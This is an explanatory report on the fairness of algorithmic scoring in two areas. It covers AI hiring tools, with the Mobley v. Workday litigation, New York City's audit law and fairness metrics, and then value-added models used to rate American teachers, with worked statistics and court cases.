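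The tool gave women and under-represented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, higher scores than the recruiters did. In shortlists based on its scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher and the share of minority applicants over 7 points higher. A more diverse shortlist could still be unfair if the tool simply favoured these groups, so the researchers looked up the applicants' careers a year later. The tool's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work and how senior the position was.

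The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and an applicant's answer to the first question affected the scores for the rest. Their scores were also close together, which made it harder to tell strong candidates from average ones.

This is good evidence that software can judge interviews better than recruiters, but it does not settle whether the software is fair. The tool's predictions were better for applicants as a whole, which does not show that the additional women and minority applicants on its shortlists were the right choices. A person's later career also depends on other employers, who may be prejudiced themselves. Finally, the result comes from one commercial tool, so it is little evidence about a general chatbot that reads resumes, or about a recruiter who sees the software's advice and tends to follow it.

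The recorded interviews that the tool scored also drove many applicants away. About 85 per cent of applicants continued when there was no interview, about 68 per cent when there was a live online interview, and 40 per cent when they had to record their answers. The recorded format put off even the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete it. In a separate survey experiment, people saw recorded interviews as less fair and expected more competition. Any advantage the software gave women in scoring could not help those who had already dropped out.

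## Hiring software in use: bias audits, lawsuits and conflicting definitions of fairness

Researchers can seldom query commercial hiring tools as freely as they can query a public language model, because the vendor owns the software, the employer holds the results, and the applicant usually sees only a rejection. Most of what outsiders know comes from audits that New York City requires, from one vendor that let academics read its code, and from a lawsuit against the software company Workday.

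### How a tool handles an application

Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. In 2024 they received over 356 million applications through its recruiting product and made over 27 million job offers. The 2024 figures come from the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness, according to an article by Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

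An employer can switch on a Workday feature called Candidate Skills Match. It extracts and compares the skills in the job posting and the applicant's resume, then rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday added two more features, Spotlight and Fetch, when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters.

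A grade can decide the outcome even if the software never rejects anyone. Suppose 400 people apply, the tool grades 60 of them "strong", and the recruiter has time to read 50 applications. If she starts with the highest grades, she makes every decision herself but never reads an application graded "good" or lower.

Many hiring tools combine parts from several companies. One program reads the resume, another scores it, and the employer sets the cutoff. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) points out that a resume-reading program can be unbiased on its own and still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking program. Suppose the first program often misses part-time jobs. These omissions do little harm until someone connects it to a ranking program that deducts points for gaps in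 employment, which then marks down more women than men. Neither vendor would find the fault by testing its own product.

### Why outsiders rarely see the data

Employers often receive only a summary of how a tool works, while vendors know little about how it performs on each employer's applicants. The lawsuit against Workday shows how hard it is to combine these two kinds of information. In May 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court for Workday's bias-testing data and its customers' applicant data. A magistrate judge refused both requests. Attorney-client privilege protected the bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. The applicant data belonged to the customers, and Workday had no right to demand it, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday.

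Maatman, Brown and Underwood, writing for the law firm Duane Morris in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay privileged. The judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its test results just because it had mentioned the testing in a public fact sheet, so a vendor can advertise that it tests for bias without disclosing what it found.

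### The four-fifths rule

The simplest check uses only the number of people in each group who applied and who passed. The selection-rate ratio is a group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. If 42 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men pass, the ratio is 42/60 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule in the federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.80 counts as adverse impact, and the employer has to show that the test is job related. In this example, at least 48 per cent of women would have to pass for the ratio to reach 0.80.

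The rule ignores sample size. If 21 of 50 women and 30 of 50 men passed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 14. With 500 of each and the same pass rates, chance is not a plausible explanation. The rule can also miss bias in tests that most people pass. GPT-3.5-turbo approved so many applicants that its ratio was about 0.98, despite its bias against Black names.

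A good ratio does not show that the test picks out good workers. It also leaves out people who never finished applying, such as the women put off by recorded interviews.

Averages can also hide differences within a group. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and 60 Black men, 60 white women, 30 Black women and 30 white men pass. Black women pass half as often as Black men, but the ratios for sex and race are both 1.00 because men, women, Black applicants and white applicants each have an overall pass rate of 45 per cent.

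The ratio also depends on which stage of hiring is measured. If women pass both screening and interview at 0.85 times the rate of men, each stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, which falls short of it. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that current regulations leave it unclear which stage to measure.

### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers who use an automated tool covered by the law must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which would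 expose the problem in the four-group example.

The law does not cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also leave out some past data, such as a particular period, if they disclose this. Vendors have no duties under the law and can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

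For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.80, perhaps because employers with worse results had more reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

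New York City did little to check whether companies were complying with Local Law 144. In 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city department that enforces the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*. The department has since promised more active enforcement.

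The published audits are often poor. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 of them that found missing demographic data and opaque methods. Some auditors reported the demographic make-up of the candidates who passed but did not compare how often qualified candidates from each group failed. If women are 40 per cent of those who pass, that could be a good or a bad result, depending on what share of the applicants were women.

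### A vendor that opened its code

The vendor pymetrics agreed to a much closer inspection. An employer's successful staff play short computer games meant to measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks, and pymetrics trains a model to pick out applicants who play in a similar way. Before the employer uses the model, pymetrics tests it on other players and discards it if it fails the four-fifths rule.

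Christo Wilson and three other researchers at Northeastern University examined this process and published the results in 2021 as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. They had access to source code and data, not just pass rates. They checked whether the bias test did what pymetrics claimed, and whether a mistake or a dishonest employee could get a biased model past it. They concluded that the company applied the four-fifths rule as it said it did.

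Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of its employees are among the paper's eight authors, which is a reason for caution. But a vendor is unlikely to open its code to outsiders on terms less favorable to itself. A more serious limit is that the researchers tested the company's own promise about pass rates. They did not establish that people who play the games well do the job well. A test before launch also could not show what happened once a particular employer's applicants played.

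### Mobley v. Workday: the allegations

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), an order by the federal judge in the case, summarises his complaint. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and been rejected every time, despite meeting the requirements. He sent one application at 12.55 am and was rejected within an hour. His resume lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, which could indicate both his race and his age. He also says he had to take personality tests on which people with depression do worse, and that Workday's tools use pymetrics and learn from each employer's existing staff.

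Workday denies all this. It told HR Dive (2026) that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". Even if this is true, a model can still discriminate through proxies. Proxies can also help an applicant, as when the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured graduates of Morehouse, a historically Black college.

### Mobley v. Workday: the rulings

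Workday first argued that it sells software and employs none of these applicants. Lin rejected that defence in July 2024. Federal job discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that a vendor becomes an agent if employers hand it a traditional function such as rejecting candidates. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and removed everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision, whereas Workday's tools allegedly do.

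At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and if the vendor were not their agent, it seemed that nobody would be. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers, and the claim of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. The disparate impact claims went ahead. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so Lin had not found that the software discriminated.

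In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The standard was again low, and the immediate effect was only to let the plaintiffs notify other applicants. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. In July 2025 she refused to exclude people screened by HiredScore's tools, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reports.

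Most of the 2026 rulings concerned which laws apply. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. Judge Lin disagreed in March, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An appeals court could therefore still reject the age claim because the plaintiffs were applicants, whether or not the software discriminated.

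In June she let claims under California law proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman and colleagues point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that applicants who live and apply for jobs in other states may also be able to use that law. In the same ruling, she removed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

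The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to turn the case into a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of these people. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. It says the expert also gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Finally, it says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

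The last argument weakens the evidence from long runs of rejections, which was already weak. By the plaintiffs' own figures, only about one application in 13 led to an offer in 2024. Even without discrimination, an applicant with a 2 per cent chance each time would have about a 13 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row. But Workday's comparison does not show that the tools don't discriminate either. Rejection and silence are common everywhere, so a useful test would have to show whether older applicants do worse when a feature is on than when it is off. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

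### One vendor, many employers

A human recruiter who misjudges an applicant costs that person one job. The same mistake in shared software can cost much more. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a fifth of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified applicant is

$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001$$

or about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same score, it is one in five. The average applicant suffers two wrong rejections in both cases, but with shared software, one person in five suffers all of them. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called this outcome homogenisation.

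Hiring software can disadvantage a group without any prejudice. If a program cannot read an unusual resume layout, the error is unrelated to race or sex, but an applicant who uses that layout will face it at every employer that uses the program. If the error is more common in one group, the software can shut many people in that group out of a large part of the job market.

Real tools fall between the two extremes. Candidate Skills Match compares a resume with a different posting each time, so an applicant can be a "low" match for one job and a "strong" match for the next. If Workday's figures are right, the disputed features could explain rejections at only 112 of about 600 employers. Lin accepted Mobley's rejections across many industries as support for his claim that the tools share a discriminatory component, but only in deciding whether the case could continue.

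### Why fairness criteria conflict

Even with complete data, an auditor would have to decide what counts as fair. Fairness could mean that every group passes at the same rate, that the same share of those who pass in each group turn out to be suitable, or that the tool makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group.

These demands usually conflict, as Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017. She was writing about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had correctly found that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. The program's maker replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both races.

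In hiring terms, let $p$ be the share of a group's applicants who would do the job well, known as the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those who pass who would do it well. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool rejects, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it passes. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

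The formula follows from counting. Out of $N$ applicants, $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ are suitable and pass. For each of them, $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ unsuitable applicants pass too. The false-positive rate is the number of unsuitable applicants who pass divided by the total number of unsuitable applicants, $(1-p)N$.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 50% of applicants in the first group and 20% in the second are qualified. In both groups, 80% of the applicants the tool selects are qualified (its positive predictive value), and the tool rejects 20% of qualified applicants (its false negative rate).

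| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable applicants who pass | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants who pass | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |
| Pass rate | 50% | 20% |

People who pass are equally likely to be suitable in both groups, and suitable people have the same chance of passing. But an unsuitable member of A is four times as likely to pass as an unsuitable member of B. B's selection rate is 40% of A's, so the tool also fails the four-fifths rule. No adjustment can make all the measures equal unless the base rates are equal or the tool completely avoids at least one kind of mistake.

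To satisfy the four-fifths rule while passing half of A, the employer would have to pass 400 members of B. Only 200 members of B are suitable, so at least half of those 400 would be unsuitable. The employer could instead pass only 250 members of A, and turn away at least 250 suitable people. In the United States, the employer could not use a lower cutoff for B, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests.

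This reasoning assumes the base rates are accurate, but the records behind them may reflect prejudice, as in the college example. If 500 members of B were really suitable, the tool would be rejecting most of them, and its error rates would only appear equal.

### Liability for unequal results

The conflict between these criteria gives some support to critics of disparate-impact law. An employer with an accurate test can fail the four-fifths rule because of differences in applicants' schooling or experience that the employer did not cause. The law lets the employer defend the test as job related, but proving this costs money and is harder when the employer cannot inspect the vendor's software. Balancing selection rates across groups may look cheaper, and the Office of Legal Counsel objects to this pressure on employers.

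Mobley's case, however, shows how few such claims would survive if plaintiffs had to prove intent. His claim of intentional discrimination failed before he had seen any of Workday's data. The court is still examining how the tools affect Black, older and disabled applicants only because he also claimed disparate impact.

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law. Private suits like Mobley's continue, but a rejected applicant may not know that software graded the application. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, so fewer of these cases are likely to start without the agency.

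### Colorado, California and the European Union

Some governments have put duties on vendors as well as employers. Under Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, both groups must document the risks of their tools and tell the state's attorney general within 90 days if they discover discrimination. Employers must also take "reasonable care" to prevent it. Legislators postponed the act once, and as of spring 2026 it was due to take effect at the end of June.

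California relies mainly on its existing discrimination law. Regulations in force since October 2025 explicitly apply that law to automated hiring tools and make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to a claim. They also require employers to keep the tools' data for four years, which could give future plaintiffs some of the records that Mobley has struggled to obtain.

The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high risk. Vendors must use representative data, document where it came from and have the system assessed before selling it. Employers must keep a human in charge, monitor the results and tell applicants that they are using AI. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. Sharma and Molamohammadi doubt that assessing a system before sale is enough,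 because a tool trained on one company's data may become biased when another company uses it on different applicants.

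## Algorithms that rank teachers

American public-school teachers who suspect that a program graded them unfairly have had more success in finding out how it works than job applicants, who have few ways to do so. Public-school teachers work for the government, which the Constitution bars from taking away a secure job without due process. Their lawsuits revealed much about value-added models, which estimate a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores.

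These models address a real problem. A teacher in a rich suburb usually has higher-scoring pupils than an equally good teacher in a poor city district, so a ranking by raw scores would largely reflect pupils' family backgrounds. Principals' ratings were not much use either. In 2009 The New Teacher Project, a nonprofit, found that in districts with a pass-or-fail rating, more than 99 per cent of teachers passed. The same year, the Obama administration announced Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion competition for education grants that favoured states willing to tie teachers' evaluations to their pupils' progress.

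### From test scores to a ranking

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, describe a model much like those that school districts use. It puts test scores on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and treats the score of pupil $i$ in year $t$ as a sum:

$$A_{it} = \beta X_{it} + \mu_j + \theta_c + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $X_{it}$ is what the school already knew about the pupil, above all earlier test scores, and $\beta$ is the weight that the model gives to it. The effect of teacher $j$ is $\mu_j$. The class shock $\theta_c$ is anything else that affects the whole class, such as building work outside on the day of the test, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything particular to the pupil. The calculation has five steps:

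1. Predict each pupil's score from $X_{it}$. Suppose the prediction for one pupil is 0.30.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. If the pupil scores 0.10, the surprise is −0.20.
3. Average the surprises of all the teacher's pupils.
4. Shrink this average towards 0, the score of an average teacher.
5. Rank the teachers, or sort them into categories such as "effective" and "ineffective".

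The fourth step is there because the average includes luck as well as teaching. The model multiplies it by its reliability, the share of the variation in such averages that comes from real differences between teachers. If the true effects have a standard deviation of $\sigma_\mu$, and each teacher has had one class of $n$ pupils a year for $T$ years, the reliability is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + (\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/n)/T}$$

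If the standard deviation is 0.15 for true teacher effects and 0.5 for pupil noise, a score based on one class of 25 has a reliability of 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.01), or about 0.69, without class shocks. Class shocks with a standard deviation of 0.1 add another 0.01 to the denominator, which lowers the reliability to about 0.53. A teacher whose pupils did 0.20 worse than predicted would then get a score of about −0.11.

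| Data for each teacher | Reliability without class shocks | Reliability with class shocks |
|---|---|---|
| One class of 10 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| One class of 25 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| One class of 50 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three classes of 25 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Adding pupils to a class doesn't average out disruptions that affect all of them, such as building work, so three ordinary classes provide more information about a teacher than one huge one. Shrinking teachers' scores toward the overall average doesn't change the order of teachers with equal amounts of data. But without it, teachers with very small classes would be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, because their averages vary most by luck.

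Chetty and colleagues studied a large city district, where the results of an elementary teacher's maths classes correlated at 0.43 from one year to the next, but at only 0.25 seven years apart. They conclude that teachers' quality itself changes over time, so they give recent classes more weight.

### How often chance misplaces a teacher

A reliability of 0.53 is good enough for some purposes. Suppose that true effects and errors both follow a bell curve, and a district ranks its teachers on one year's scores. About 98 per cent of the teachers ranked in the bottom 5 per cent are below average, so a principal who used the list to decide whose lessons to visit would waste few visits. But only about 41 per cent of them truly belong in the bottom 5 per cent, so a district that dismissed everyone on the list would mostly dismiss teachers who don't belong there.

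*Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models* (Schochet and Chiang, 2010), a report for the US Department of Education, estimates how often these models would wrongly flag an average teacher or overlook one who was clearly better or worse than average. Both error rates were about 25 per cent with three years of data and 35 per cent with one. The average error rate across all teachers who could be misclassified was lower, at 10 to 20 per cent. A district can reduce one kind of error by moving its cutoff, but this increases the other kind.

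### Do the scores measure teaching?

More years of data reduce noise, but they do not fix a model that compares unlike pupils. Principals rarely assign children to classes at random. They may give difficult children to a teacher who copes well with them, or place a child in the classroom a parent insists on.

The economist Jesse Rothstein devised a test for this in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010). A teacher cannot influence what pupils learned before meeting them, so a sound model should show that fifth-grade teachers have no effect on fourth-grade progress. In data from North Carolina, three widely used models showed large effects of this kind. Schools were evidently sorting pupils in ways that the models did not account for. For example, pupils who were lucky on last year's test will tend to score lower this year, and a teacher who receives many of them may get the blame.

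Chetty and colleagues found similar sorting in their district but concluded that it did little harm. They used about 18 million test scores from 2.5 million children to measure what they call forecast bias. Suppose one teacher's estimated effect, based on past classes, is 0.10 higher than another's. If pupils are then assigned to the two teachers at random and their average scores differ by 0.10, the forecast bias is zero. If the scores differ by only 0.08, it is 20 per cent.

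The researchers could not assign pupils at random, so they studied what happened when teachers changed schools. Few parents move a child to another school over one teacher, so if a highly rated fourth-grade teacher leaves, the next fourth grade should do worse than the last one by a predictable amount. The changes in scores closely matched the predictions. Forecast bias was 2.6 per cent, with a margin of error reaching 9.1 per cent, but it exceeded 40 per cent in models that ignored pupils' earlier scores. The researchers also linked the children to their parents' tax records and found that adding family income and other details missing from the model would have changed the forecasts by 0.3 per cent at most.

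In 2017 Rothstein reproduced these results in North Carolina but found that the staff changes coincided with changes in how well prepared the pupils were. After adjusting for this, he estimated that the variance due to bias was perhaps 10 to 35 per cent as large as the variance of teachers' true effects. Chetty and colleagues replied that the coincidence was largely an artefact, because the same past scores were used to calculate both the teachers' ratings and the measure of preparation. Two experiments by Thomas Kane and others, which assigned classes to teachers at random, also found little bias, but they compared teachers only within the same school.

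A model with a small average bias can still be seriously wrong about a minority of teachers. Suppose it underrates one teacher in 20 by 0.10, which is two-thirds of the true spread in the worked example, and rates everyone else accurately. The forecast bias would be only about 2 per cent, well within Chetty and colleagues' margin of error.

The scores do seem to reflect lasting effects on pupils. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) reports that pupils of highly rated primary teachers were more likely to go to college, earned more as adults and were less likely to have children as teenagers. It estimates that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 per cent with an average one would raise the lifetime income of a class by about $250,000 in present value, or some $9,000 a pupil in a class of 28. Rothstein found these results sensitive to the choice of control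 variables. The test data end in 2009, before most districts attached serious consequences to such scores, and Chetty and colleagues warn that high stakes may change teachers' behaviour and make the scores less informative.

In April 2014 the American Statistical Association, the country's main body of statisticians, issued guidance on the models in its *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014). According to a summary by the National Council on Teacher Quality, which favours evaluating teachers partly by pupils' progress, the statement's concerns included that the models measure correlation, not causation, and that teachers account for only 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in pupils' results. Teachers can still matter a great deal when their share of the variation is this small. In the worked example, they account for 0.15², or about 2 per cent, of the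 variation in scores, yet replacing a teacher at the fifth percentile with an average one would raise the whole class's scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

SAS, the software company that sells the best-known value-added model, disputed press reports that the statisticians had condemned the method. Its *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014) maintains that their statement called only for rigour and responsible use, and that SAS's model largely follows the statement's recommendations. Education researchers were more hostile to using the scores in personnel decisions. The American Educational Research Association's *AERA Issues Statement on the Use of Value-Added Models* cautions against using them for any high-stakes decision about educators.

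### Prejudice or noise

For most teachers, the main fault in these scores is noise. The usual formulas leave out the teacher's race and sex. The model learns from pupils' test results, not from managers' opinions of teachers, so it cannot copy those opinions the way the admissions program at St George's copied its selectors' decisions. A score can still be unfair to a teacher because of which pupils they teach. It can also be a poor target, since raising test results is only part of good teaching.

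Teaching poor pupils can lower a teacher's score because of how models adjust for luck in earlier tests. Last year's result is partly luck, so a model usually predicts that pupils will move some way back towards the average. Suppose it predicts a move of a fifth of the distance, and a teacher gets a class of poor pupils whose true level is 0.50 below average. The model predicts −0.40. An average teacher keeps the class at −0.50, which is 0.10 below the prediction, and this lowers the teacher's score.

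Including poverty or the class's average past score among the inputs can remove this penalty, but if poor children do get weaker teachers, the model may count the effect of weak teaching as an effect of poverty. Chetty and colleagues guard against this by estimating the weights on these inputs from differences between pupils who had the same teacher. SAS's model has traditionally left out poverty and race, on the grounds that a pupil's own past scores already reflect them.

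The link between poverty and teachers' scores can be tiny when the model includes a full set of controls. In the district Chetty and colleagues studied, an extra $10,000 of parental income went with an increase of less than 0.0001 in the teacher's estimated effect. But a smaller 2010 study of Californian high schools by Xiaoxia Newton and colleagues found that the same teacher typically got a lower rating when teaching less advantaged pupils, even after the model adjusted for their background. The strength of the link probably depends heavily on which controls a district uses and how accurately the school records them.

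The evidence is weakest for teachers of disabled pupils. Chetty and colleagues left out classes in which more than a quarter of the pupils received special education, because several teachers may teach such a class, so their reassuring result does not cover the teachers most likely to have a complaint. Tests written for one grade also poorly measure the progress of children far below that level. A model that records disability or limited English only as yes or no treats a child with mild dyslexia the same as one with a severe learning disability, and a child who arrived in the country last month the same as one who is nearly fluent.

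Some teachers' scores are also noisier than others'. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out in 2010 that pupils in poor areas change schools more often, which leaves their teachers with smaller and less representative samples. If ten of 25 pupils move away before the test, the reliability in the worked example drops from 0.53 to 0.46. If a system does not shrink its averages, teachers with smaller samples are more likely to rank at the top or bottom by chance.

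Human observers, the usual alternative to ranking algorithms, produce larger racial gaps. Matthew Steinberg and Lauren Sartain reported in 2021 that black teachers in Chicago received lower ratings for observed lessons than white teachers did. Differences in value-added scores explained none of the gap. Most of it came from differences between schools, and the rest from the poverty, earlier attainment and past misconduct of the pupils in each teacher's classes. Having an observer of the same race made no difference. In 2018 Shanyce Campbell and Matthew Ronfeldt found, using data from several American districts, that teachers whose classes had many black, Hispanic or low-scoring pupils also received lower ratings. This gap persisted where researchers had assigned the classes at random.

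Observers probably rated black teachers lower because a lesson looks better when the pupils are already doing well, and black teachers more often work in schools where pupils are struggling. The results don't suggest that observers were punishing them for their race. Value-added models try to adjust for differences between pupils, but most observation systems do not. A district that dropped value-added scores and relied entirely on observers could therefore make its ratings less noisy but widen the racial gap in them.

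### Sarah Wysocki and the inflated scores

In the summer of 2011, the Washington, D.C., school district dismissed 206 teachers for poor performance. One was Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher whose story *The Washington Post* reported the following March. Observers had praised her lessons. But a value-added score made up half of her rating under IMPACT, the evaluation system the district had introduced in 2009, and that score was low enough to outweigh the praise.

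Wysocki suspected that her rating was low because her pupils' earlier scores had been inflated. Fourteen of her 25 pupils came from a school where 29 per cent of fourth-graders had reached the "advanced" level in reading, about five times the district average. She said some of them could barely read. The test's publisher had already listed that school among 41 with unusually many erasures, which can be a sign that adults corrected the answers. The district considered the evidence inconclusive and did not reinstate her.

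Suppose such cheating had inflated the 14 scores by half a standard deviation, and the model raised its prediction by 0.7 points for each point of past score. Its prediction for each of those 14 students would be 0.35 too high, and the class average would fall short of the prediction by 0.35 × 14/25, or about 0.20. That is more than the standard deviation of true teacher effects in the worked example.

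The mathematician Cathy O'Neil opened her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction* with this case. She argues that 25 or 30 pupils are far too few to judge a teacher by. She also argues that the district had no way to discover its mistakes, because it treated the score as proof that the teachers it dismissed were bad. Wysocki found a job in a richer Virginia district within days, and O'Neil concludes that a poor school lost a good teacher to a rich one.

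O'Neil is right about small classes. Her argument about feedback was fair when the district dismissed Wysocki, but in 2017 Melinda Adnot and colleagues published a study of what happened when low-rated teachers left Washington schools. They found that the replacements raised achievement by about 0.14 standard deviations in reading and 0.21 in maths. So on average, IMPACT was identifying teachers whose pupils could do better with someone else. We can't tell from that average, which also relies on test scores, whether Wysocki was one of them.

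Even if she had understood the formula perfectly, it would not have told her whether somebody at another school had altered the answer sheets. That was a bigger problem for her than the formula's secrecy, which her case is often cited to illustrate. The scores could also be miscalculated. In December 2013 the district disclosed that Mathematica, the research company that calculated them, had made an error affecting 44 teachers, one of whom the district had dismissed.

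### Lederman v. King

Sheri Lederman taught fourth grade in Great Neck, a suburb of New York City. The state gave her a growth score of 14 out of 20 for 2012–13 and 1 out of 20 for 2013–14, which lowered her rating to "Ineffective". The following year her rating was "Effective" again. In 2013–14, 61 per cent of her pupils met the state's standard in English and 72 per cent in maths, compared with a state average of 31 per cent. The state had no procedure for appealing the score, so she sued.

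New York was using student growth percentiles, a method closely related to value-added models (Education Week, 2016). It compares each pupil with others who had similar past scores. One child in the case had ranked at the top of the state in third-grade maths, with a score of 394. The model predicted 399 for fourth grade. The child got 64 questions right and two wrong and scored 377, which gave Lederman a growth score of 27 out of 100. A pupil who starts at the top of the scale has almost no room to improve, and one or two mistakes can lower their score sharply.

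The state answered that Lederman was confusing attainment with growth. Its expert testified that 26 of 32 pupils had done worse than similar children elsewhere. He also identified the 100 teachers whose pupils most resembled hers and found that 85 were rated effective or highly effective and only three were rated ineffective.

In *Matter of Lederman v King*, the judge, McDonough (2016), held that Lederman's score was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for official decisions without a sound basis in reason or fact. He cited evidence of bias against teachers with very strong or very weak pupils, the small size of her class, and the state's failure to explain why her score fell from 14 to 1. He was most troubled that the state rated a fixed 7 per cent of teachers "ineffective", the lowest category, every year, and would have done so even if every pupil in New York had made great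 progress.

McDonough set aside the comparison with 100 similar teachers because it lacked detail, but it deserved more attention. Only 3 per cent of them were rated "ineffective", well below the statewide 7 per cent, which doesn't suggest that teachers with strong pupils were at special risk. Noise explains the swing at least as well as bias does. With a reliability of 0.53, about 16 in every 1,000 exactly average teachers would fall into the bottom 7 per cent in any one year. In a state with tens of thousands of teachers, many would get a result like Lederman's by chance.

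The ruling cancelled one teacher's score for one year. McDonough did not decide whether the model itself was lawful. He held that the teacher's wider challenge was moot because New York had by then suspended the use of such scores in employment decisions for four years and created an appeal procedure. O'Neil welcomed the decision in a blog post, *Teacher growth score "capricious" and "arbitrary", judge rules* (mathbabe, 2016), and grouped growth scores with value-added models.

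### Houston's secret formula

The Houston school district paid SAS to score its teachers with EVAAS, the company's Educational Value-Added Assessment System. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It never came close to that goal, but between 20 and 25 per cent of those teachers left in each of three years. Seven teachers and their union sued in 2014, according to their press release, reprinted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017).

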